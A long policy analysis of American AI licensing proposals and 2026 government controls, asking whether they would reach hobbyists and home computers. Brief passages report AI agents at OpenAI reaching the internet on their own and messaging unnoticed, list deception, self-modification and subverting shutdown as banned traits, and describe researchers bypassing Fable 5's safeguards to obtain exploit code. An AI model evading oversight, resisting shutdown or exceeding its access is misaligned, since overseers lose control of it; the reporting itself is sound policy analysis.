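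The same critic worried about people who modify image generators as a hobby. Stable Diffusion, a popular open model, was trained on about two billion pictures, with captions of just under 20 tokens each. That comes to about 40 billion tokens, a twenty-fifth of the trillion-token cutoff, unless repeated passes over the same captions count. The critic had put it closer, within a factor of ten. The critic's prediction that later image models would pass a trillion tokens was more plausible, and most people who share modified versions of them are hobbyists.

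The Center replied that the definition described the models the administration would have legal authority over, not the ones it would restrict. It said the definition had to be broad because developers can't predict a model's exact capabilities before training it. A fast-track exemption would cover harmless models, and the law would not affect existing open models.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that Congress often writes a broad definition into a statute and lets an agency issue a narrower, more technical one that it can update. A hobbyist who falls under the broad definition would still not know whether they needed permission, because that would depend on rules that officials hadn't written yet and could change without another vote in Congress. Even a fast-track exemption usually means filling in a form and waiting for an answer.

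The Center dropped the data criterion and said it would move to a tiered system, in which developers in the lower tiers would have to report to the government but wouldn't need a license. It also corrected a statement about who would be affected, and now said that only a few laboratories "and people working with their models" would be regulated. Critics replied that this phrase covered many thousands of people, because the most popular Llama 2 weights alone had more than 500,000 downloads. The Center still wanted to prevent developers from publishing the weights of future models that pushed the frontier of open AI forward.

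Several people who supported some regulation agreed that requiring licenses for fine-tuning Llama 2 would be absurd and impossible to enforce, though at least one person asked what would be so crazy about it. Nobody seems to have intended to cover hobbyists. The Center's staff had apparently not worked out which models their numbers would cover. The episode is the best early evidence that careless drafting can make a proposal aimed at large developers cover small ones. The mistake was easy to find once people compared the numbers with real models, and the Center fixed it before any legislator took up the text.

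### The model bill of 2024

The tiers appeared in the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a complete draft for members of Congress to use or adapt. The draft corresponded to one part of a 284-page action plan from the consultancy Gladstone AI. No member of Congress had sponsored it when Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute attacked it in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. The blogger Zvi, who sympathized with its aims, gave it the most careful public reading, going through it clause by clause in *RTFB*.

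A new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration would have sorted AI systems into four levels of concern. Initially, a system was of low concern if its final training run took less than 10^24 FLOP, and its developer would apparently have had no duties. Any other system was of at least medium concern. Whoever trained it had to register the plan in advance, stating who would train it, where, why and with how much computation. They also had to test the system every month during training and stop if it scored 80 percent on any of a list of benchmarks. A system with that score was of high concern and needed permits. The administration had a year to define "extremely high-concern" systems and 30 months to write the rules for deploying them. One consideration was whether there was mathematical proof that the system was safe, which nobody could have provided.

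The first threshold, 10^24 FLOP, was a hundredth of the 10^26 common in other proposals, and Zvi thought it too low. A standard estimate is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token. By that estimate, the largest Llama 2 took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the threshold. Meta's next large open model, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, had about seven times as much training data and took roughly 6 × 10^24. Meta released it nine days after the Center announced the bill in its *Release* (2024). The new definition left out Llama 2, which had caused the trouble in 2023, but it would have put Llama 3 in the medium tier if the clause exempting existing systems hadn't applied.

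High-concern systems needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights, and deployment. The hardware permit covered one collection of machines, and the owner had to apply again to expand the collection substantially. The training permit covered one system with the features the developer had declared, the weights permit covered one set of weights, and the deployment permit covered one version of a model for one set of users.

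The bill offered a fast-track form of less than two pages for some systems, such as self-driving cars, fraud detection, search engines, weather forecasting and image generators. Chilson complained that the new agency would govern everything "from weather forecasting to weapons." Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, replied in a letter to the magazine that the bill explicitly exempted weather models. According to Zvi, weather forecasting was on the fast-track list, which is close to an exemption but still requires an application. Most weather models would also have been well below 10^24 FLOP, so their developers wouldn't have needed even the short form.

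The hardware provisions come closest to the literal claim. The bill would have created a registry of high-performance AI hardware, and Reason quotes a clause making it a crime to "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" even one covered chip without the required form. This is a reporting duty rather than a license, since nobody had to approve the purchase, but it would have applied to individuals. It would have affected people who buy gaming cards only if those cards counted as high-performance. Chilson doesn't say whether they did, and Zvi asked the same question after reading the clause, so the draft seems to have left the matter unclear. A registry limited to chips like the H100 would have affected almost no households, but if the definition had used a speed that gaming cards later reached, buying a graphics card could have required a federal form.

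The emergency powers were broader still. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, or longer with Congress's consent. The government could then suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware, or order a general moratorium on frontier AI. Chilson adds that officials could seize and destroy hardware and post guards at its location. The administrator could also act without the president at first, for six months according to Chilson and two according to Green-Lowe. These powers were meant for threats to national security, but "limit access to hardware" contains no obvious exception for machines in people's homes.

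The draft also made the rules easier to tighten than to loosen. Every year the administrator had to review the thresholds for high-concern systems and fix any that were inadequate, but Zvi noted that the administrator had no matching duty to relax any that had become unnecessary. A court could set aside a stricter rule only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so posed no major security risk or that the administrator had exceeded their authority. If Congress rejected a rule, the agency could issue it again after changing a single important threshold or penalty by 20 percent, a provision Zvi wanted removed. Critics who make the gradual claim usually have to argue from what governments tend to do over time, but they could cite these provisions directly.

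### Three people under the bill

The bill would have imposed no duties on someone who downloaded Llama 2 and ran it on a gaming PC, because the model was below the first threshold and already existed. Either fact alone would have been enough. Running a medium-concern model would also have carried no duties, because the duties to register and test fell on whoever trained the system.

Possessing the weights of a high-concern model, however, would have required a permit, and using a frontier model without a permit would have been a misdemeanor, with a penalty of six months to a year plus fines. Someone who obtained such a model and ran it privately at home could have been prosecuted. Someone using the same model through a website would presumably have been covered by the company's deployment permit. The license would still have been for a model and not a computer, but an ordinary user would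 have needed it, which wasn't true under any of the 2023 proposals.

Few people would have had the chance to break this rule, because the company would have struggled to publish the weights. The bill required officials to weigh the risks and benefits of open models fairly and forbade automatic decisions. But they also had to consider whether the developer could monitor the system, shut it down, trace its use and prevent dangerous modifications, and no developer can do these things once the weights are public. Zvi, who favored strict rules, concluded that an open-weight model in the high tier could not reasonably pass. Chilson wrote that open-source projects would have to verify every user's identity and ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest." Green-Lowe called the claim about tracking users false, but responded that open-source projects would pay no application fees and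 that regulators had to treat them fairly. Neither point addresses whether the projects would have to identify their users. The indirect claim is therefore largely right about this bill for high-concern models.

The second person fine-tunes a downloaded model, say to write in the style of a favorite author, which might take an evening. They would have needed no permission if the model stayed in the low tier. The rules are less clear for a medium-concern model. The tiers depended on the computation used in a system's "final training run," which could mean only the fine-tuning, a tiny amount, or could include the original training. If it included the original training, a hobbyist would have had to register a plan with the federal government, report the model's benchmark scores and test it monthly.

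Fine-tuning a high-concern model would have required a permit on any reading, and "improving" a frontier model without one was a misdemeanor. Zvi thought the fast track might be meant mostly for small fine-tuning jobs. That would help people who modify image generators, which were on the list of examples, but a general chatbot with a new writing style wasn't clearly on it. Because each permit was specific to a system and its declared features, someone who experimented often might have had to apply repeatedly.

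The bill set up a full licensing regime for frontier models, and a company training one had to apply for all four permits. Three randomly chosen human officials, called "AI Judges" in the draft, considered each application with help from private technical evaluators and were supposed to decide within 60 days. They could demand outside audits, limits on computation, or insurance. For the training permit, the company had to predict the system's capabilities, explain why they would be safe, and plan to halt if the predictions were wrong. If the judges refused, the company could go to an appeals board and then to court. Training the model anyway, or knowingly violating a permit's conditions, was a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison.

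Officials would also have scored the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation. Zvi worried that this could lock out newcomers or let an administration refuse a company it disliked, which is a concrete version of the entrenchment objection. The penalties also created a strange incentive not to apply, because going ahead after a rejection would have been a felony, while never applying would have been only a misdemeanor.

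### Later drafts

In December 2024 a group of senators proposed a narrower kind of approval. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office that could block the deployment of risky frontier models. The office would also have overseen certain chips ("covered integrated circuits") and companies that sell cloud computing. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

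The Center for AI Policy rewrote its bill the following spring. The new version applied only to the largest general-purpose systems, and it exempted narrow AI and any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). It would have exempted nearly every company in the industry, while the Center's definition from less than two years earlier covered thousands of hobbyists' models. Independent auditors would check a frontier system's safeguards, and a federal office would review the audit before issuing a deployment permit. The announcement's hardware standards are for AI data centers, which would have to meet minimum levels of security and know who their customers were.

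## What would the American bills of 2025 and 2026 cover?

The two federal bills most relevant to the claim about home computers would not require anyone to get permission to own one. The first, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the largest models to take part in government tests. The second, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause work on large models and then require federal approval to release them. It would also ban some AI systems, and the ban reportedly covers possession, so it could affect someone who has downloaded a model.

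### A testing bill that plans for licensing

In 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal wanted an oversight body to license AI companies. S. 2938, which Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would start with mandatory testing instead. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a program for testing "advanced" AI systems, including attempts by expert teams to get around their safeguards. Developers would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over the code, the training data, the weights and details of how they had trained the system. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting these duties, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

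A system counts as advanced if its training took more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes bills. The energy secretary could write a rule with a different definition, but the rule would need Congress's approval. This makes the definition much harder to change than the thresholds in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft.

The bill falls short of licensing because officials couldn't block a model's release over bad test results. The department would give each developer a formal report on the risks it found, but the developer could release the model anyway. Officials would still have some leverage, since a company that hadn't supplied everything they asked for would be out of compliance and couldn't deploy. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test, and it's unclear whether a developer would have to wait for the results before deploying.

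The bill's definition of a developer is more relevant to ordinary users, because it covers any person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. "Person" includes individuals, and the bill has no exemption based on revenue or spending.

Someone who downloads a model owns a copy of it, much as a reader owns a copy of a novel while the author keeps the rights. A court would probably take "owns" to mean the rights holder, because otherwise every user of a large open-weight model would be a developer. The bill's reference to interstate commerce, which it defines as federal gun law does, also suggests that home users aren't developers, because running a model at home for private purposes isn't clearly using it in interstate commerce. Neither argument is certain to succeed, and the drafters could have avoided the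 problem by leaving out "owns".

People who fine-tune models face a more serious risk. S. 2938 does not define "substantially modifies." Its 10^26 threshold applies to the system's training, and unlike the final version of California's SB 1047, the bill sets no minimum for the computation used in fine-tuning. A few hours of fine-tuning could therefore make someone a developer if the original model was large enough.

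A hobbyist who did count as a developer would have to participate in the program even without sharing the modified model, because that duty doesn't depend on deployment. Posting the weights online would count as deployment, since the U.S. Senate text defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to an advanced system outside the developer's custody, and expressly includes open-source releases. The fine has a minimum but no maximum, so a week-long violation would cost an individual or a large company at least $7 million. None of this would affect people who use or modify models below the threshold.

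S. 2938 would also require the energy secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, including recommendations on certification and licensing. The plan would have to outline "automated and continuous monitoring of AI hardware usage" and of cloud computing, and keep the rules effective as algorithms become more efficient, which could mean lower compute thresholds. The testing program would develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization."

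People who make the gradual version of the claim could reasonably cite these clauses. The bill doesn't define "AI hardware", so the monitoring plan could cover only data centers or extend to gaming cards. Zvi found the same gap in the 2024 draft's chip registry. But the secretary would only make recommendations, and Congress would have to pass another law before anyone needed a license or had their hardware monitored. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

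The bill has made little progress. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and only one of the committee's 28 members had cosponsored it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### A pause, then permission

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause work on less powerful "advanced" systems, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to write the rules under which that work could resume.

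The Sanders bill would set the threshold for an advanced system at 10^25 or more training operations, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary cited in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That is a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. A cluster of about 100,000 H100s, the size at which SB 1047 would have required checks on customers, could in theory perform 10^25 operations in a little over a day. It would need about 12 days to reach the S. 2938 threshold of 10^26.

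Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, whose weights it published in July 2024. That model would count as advanced under the Sanders-Casar bill's lower threshold but not under S. 2938. People who already had the weights could presumably keep running it during the pause, since the pause is on development. Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it further trains a system already over the threshold. Whether hobbyists could fine-tune the model during the pause would depend on whether "development" includes small changes to a finished model.

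The 10^25 figure is part of the definition Congress would vote on. If the new department could later lower it by rule, small developers would have less protection than under S. 2938, which requires Congress to approve any change.

Stan reports that the pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. These conditions are unusual because both depend on the government. Congress could prolong the pause by underfunding the department, and a president could do so by not filling its posts. President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, but an administration that refused to staff the department out of opposition to the law would keep the pause, its strictest part, in force.

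After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is full licensing of both the company and the product, since officials could refuse either one. Publishing a model's weights would almost certainly count as public release, so open-weight models above the threshold would need approval too.

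### The ban on superintelligence

The permanent ban covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar issued before introducing the bill, described a broader ban. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

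Changing the standard from matching people to exceeding them narrows the definition. A model that does many kinds of office work as well as a competent employee might match human performance broadly without exceeding it in most areas. The wording on easy modification would matter most for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model or connect it to other software. Under that test, a developer would have to consider what other people could turn the model into, as well as what it could do at release.

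The bill bans superintelligence, which the North Dakota Legislative Council (2026) described in July as theoretical and not yet developed by anyone. It also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," some of which are already common, so the ban could cover existing models, including ones people have downloaded.

### Six traits

Reason, the libertarian magazine that attacked the Center for AI Policy's bill in 2024, criticized the Sanders-Casar bill in November 2026. It reported that the bill defines a precursor characteristic as any that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of them, and would count a company's internal use as deployment.

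The first trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* included among the abilities to be banned. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office released it on September 3, about three weeks before the bill.

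When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI," so by their account existing systems have at least two of these traits. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' current systems. It also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because Anthropic was using AI in its research. People could dispute whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Reason points out that the bill covers a system that automates the research, regardless of how much it speeds up the work.

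The conclusion seems right if the quotations are representative. In that case, a company could wait out the pause, obtain a charter and submit its plans, and still be unable to release a model that was good at AI research, because the ban on precursors is separate from the approval process. The licensing scheme would then apply mainly to large models that lacked all six traits, and there may be few of those as models improve.

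How far the ban extends below the frontier depends on how the definition relates to the list of traits. A court might decide that a trait counts only if it could lead to superintelligence in the system in question. The ban would then not cover a small chatbot that lies while playing a character in a game, because its lying could not lead to superintelligence. Or the court might decide that Congress had already settled the matter by listing deception, in which case the ban would cover almost any chatbot. The second reading would be absurd, and judges usually try to avoid absurd results, but a person facing prison would want a firmer assurance.

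The self-modification trait can depend on how someone sets up a model. A model that only answers questions can't change itself, but if its owner lets it run programs on a computer that holds its weights, it may be able to fine-tune a copy of itself or rewrite its standing instructions. The bill applies to "systems," so a hobbyist could conceivably create a banned one by connecting a legal model to ordinary software.

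### Could the ban apply to someone with a downloaded model?

Under the wording that Reason reports, an open-weight model below the 10^25 line could still be illegal to keep if it were good enough at finding and exploiting security flaws. The prohibition applies to any person, "possess" is one of the forbidden acts, and the magazine describes no minimum amount of training computation for a system with a precursor trait. The 10^25 line determines which systems fall under the pause and the charters.

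People who use a model through a website don't possess it, so they would be affected only if the company had to withdraw it. Someone who runs the model at home has the weights on a drive, and running them might count as internal deployment. The funding ban might also cover someone who donates to an open-source project training such a model.

According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so a person who had no idea that a downloaded model could do anything dangerous would have a good defense.

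Recklessness is a lower standard than knowledge, which the Supreme Court required in *Staples v. United States* (1994), a case about a rifle that could fire automatically. The owner denied knowing that it could, and the statute didn't specify a state of mind. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove the owner knew about the features that made the rifle a machine gun. Under a recklessness standard, if a model's download page advertised its ability to break into computers, a prosecutor could argue that anyone who read the page and kept the model was aware of the risk. That argument would be much weaker against someone who used a small model to summarize recipes.

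Sanders and Casar proposed up to 20 years in prison for individuals, comparing this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. For companies, they proposed a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forcing a company to dissolve. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the 20-year maximum would apply in some cases. A judge would be very unlikely to give a hobbyist a sentence close to that maximum, but even a small chance of a felony charge would make many people delete their models.

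The possession clause differs from licensing because it would ban possession without offering a permit. The 2024 model bill also restricted possession, but it let people apply for a permit. The Sanders-Casar clause appears to be stricter for home users than any other proposal for AI models described so far. It still wouldn't support the critics' usual claim, taken literally, because people could buy and own any computer, though the government would forbid them to keep certain files on it.

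### What the sponsors say they want

The sponsors' public statements don't suggest that they want to prosecute people for what is on their home computers. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people can't control. Its examples all came from large companies. In one, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The office also pointed out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and accused them of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises.

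The OpenAI example helps explain why the ban is so broad. The agents were inside the company, so a law covering only public releases would not have applied to them. A ban on internal deployment would apply, and a ban on possession would stop a company from claiming that it was merely storing a dangerous model. Sponsors thinking about OpenAI's servers may not have noticed that the same words describe a file on someone's laptop. Much the same happened in 2023, when the Center for AI Policy wrote a definition for frontier laboratories and found that it covered Llama 2.

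According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. That is true of the pause, which applies only to systems at or above 10^25 operations. The precursor ban depends on what a system can do, so his statement is less reassuring about that part of the bill.

The sponsors' enforcement plans also fit companies better than individuals. The new department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can retrain it and replace the old version. To remove a capability from every copy of an open-weight model, officials would have to find the copies or persuade the owners to delete them. The sponsors haven't proposed searching people's computers, but a possession offense that covered open-weight models would be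 nearly impossible to enforce consistently without similar searches.

Congress could exempt ordinary users and still serve the sponsors' purpose. It could limit the possession clause to companies that develop AI or to people who intend to deploy a banned system, or it could exempt copies that people downloaded lawfully before the act took effect. The last option would leave existing dangerous models in circulation, which the sponsors might not accept. Covering only models trained with more than a set amount of compute would also protect most hobbyists, but it would exempt small models with dangerous skills, which are presumably part of the reason for banning traits.

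### Support, opposition and a narrower bill

Some people in the AI industry support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and objected to "playing such games" with it. Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking personally, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path. Cappelletti still thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, where members have struggled to agree on much milder rules.

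Some people who take the danger seriously have also had reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for pushing Congress to act but wanted "a more measured approach." Casar said others, including people in the industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the American pause would not depend on them. Pausing first makes sense if the sponsors are right that the companies are losing control of their systems, because an accident in an American laboratory would be dangerous whatever China did. It makes less sense to people who think the main danger is that another country will develop advanced AI first.

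Casar has since suggested a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI and the process repeats. In an interview released on November 11, he said the bill would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

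A narrow ban could be better or worse for ordinary users depending on what it prohibited. If it banned using AI to develop more capable frontier models, it would apply to a few laboratories and hardly anyone else. If it copied the first precursor trait, it would ban possessing any system capable of such research. Many programmers already use AI to write machine learning code, some with models on their own computers.

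Like S. 2938, the Sanders-Casar bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If it lapses, supporters will have to introduce a new bill in the next Congress, which could omit the possession clause. Legislators could also copy the clause into a bill with a better chance of passing.

### Rules without licenses

Most of the other AI bills in Congress have nothing to do with permission to build or release models. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill by Madeleine Dean and Peter Welch that would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out which of their works a developer had trained on. Another, the SCAM Act, would require online platforms to take reasonable steps against fraudulent paid advertisements. Neither bill had gone beyond introduction by August.

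States have passed laws about frontier models themselves, and two of the best known require developers to disclose information but not to get permission. Newsom signed California's SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, on the same day that Hawley introduced S. 2938. The law has been in force since January 2026 and applies to people and companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation by a large developer, but it has no power to approve or reject a model.

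SB 53 also handles fine-tuning more carefully than S. 2938 does. The 10^26 total includes any fine-tuning, but a person counts as a frontier developer only if they have used, or plan to use, that much computation themselves. Someone who downloads a very large model and fine-tunes it for an evening doesn't take on the original developer's duties. California's technology department has to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

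New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Large frontier developers will have to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because the main duties in both states depend on a company's revenue, cheaper computing won't by itself subject hobbyists to them.

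The table separates the two parts of the Sanders-Casar bill because they would affect users so differently.

| Bill or law | Owning a computer | Running a model | Fine-tuning | Releasing weights | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (not passed) | No | Probably not, unless "owns" includes people with a copy | Possibly, if it substantially modifies a model above 10^26 FLOP | Only after meeting the testing program's duties, if above 10^26 FLOP | Testing and disclosure to the government, but no permission needed |
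| Sanders-Casar bill, pause and charters (not passed) | No | Apparently not | Possibly, for models at or above 10^25 FLOP | Needs federal approval at or above 10^25 FLOP | Paused, then limited to companies with a charter |
| Sanders-Casar bill, precursor ban (not passed) | No | Banned if the system has a listed trait | Banned if the system has a listed trait | Banned if the system has a listed trait | Banned if the system has a listed trait |
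| California SB 53 (in force) | No | No | Only if the fine-tuner's own training exceeds 10^26 FLOP | Developer must publish a report, but needs no permission | Safety plans and incident reports, mainly for large companies |
| New York RAISE Act (due in January 2027) | No | No | Not for hobbyists | Large companies must publish safety protocols | Safety protocols and incident reports for large companies |

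## What happened where governments began to approve models?

In 2026, while the licensing bills were pending in Congress, the Trump administration began deciding who could use some of the most capable American models. It had no licensing law, so it relied on export controls and requests to companies. China has required approval for public AI services since 2023, and India asked for something similar for two weeks in 2024. All three governments directed these measures at companies that offered models to other people, and none required permission to own a computer or run a downloaded model on it.

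### From Mythos to the June order

In the United States, the sequence of events began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to selected partners for defensive work. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper for the most powerful new models on Earth." Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reported that some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI."

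President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up something milder. It directed officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners," and help choose those partners. The public could wait longer than 30 days, since the partners get the model first.

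The order adds that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. This disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section, and a later section preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

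### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of security partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the general public.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic would need a license before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and could face criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.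 Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

Lutnick's letter didn't explain the concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to researchers at Amazon, who found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated in an open letter.

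The administration relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote in a post that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Enterprise AI World).

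The approval came with conditions. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for reinstating it and offered no hearing or appeal.

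### How export law can work like a license

Congress never passed a law requiring licenses for AI models, but export law already contains a licensing system. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department can do this without publishing a rule, by sending a single company an "is informed" letter saying that particular exports now need a license. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

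Export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export." The department then treated use of the model over the internet as a release, so any foreign customer who typed a question into Fable was receiving an export, wherever they were. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign customers from the rest, so the rule stopped Americans from using the model too. Officials could keep the model offline by not granting a license, the same power a licensing statute would have given them.

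The legal basis for this is doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes two grounds in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person in every country. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had concluded that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks that authority now.

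An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing partly that it went beyond what the statute allows. The withdrawal on June 30 made a ruling less likely, because courts usually don't decide disputes that have ended. The department could therefore try the same method again without knowing whether it is lawful.

Even if this use of export law is lawful, it is an incomplete substitute for a licensing statute. Officials cannot use it to control training a model or using it privately within the country, as long as no foreigner gets access. A company that could verify its customers' nationality could also keep serving Americans, though users might then have to show identification before using a chatbot.

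### GPT-5.6 and a request from the government

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 returned to its listed users, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had shown the government the models and its plans beforehand. At the government's request, it gave access only to a small group of partners and told officials who those partners were. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents the limit as a short-term step and the quickest way to a wider launch. It adds that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them.

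Sam Altman was blunter, opening a post about the restriction with "Bad news," according to the Center for American Progress. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light," and the broad launch followed a day later, after the public had waited 13 days. Later that month Google said it had also given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

OpenAI received a request, not an order, and no known law would have stopped it from going ahead on June 26. But the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market.

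### The framework that nobody outside can read

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but declined to release it. The June order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, staff went through the document with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling," according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

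Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either criterion. It excludes open models, and under one clause, nothing in the document can be read as restricting them after release. Companies can submit a nearly finished model to the government for up to 30 days. The government would hold it in a high-security environment and log access in detail, and the developer's own employees might have only limited use of it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

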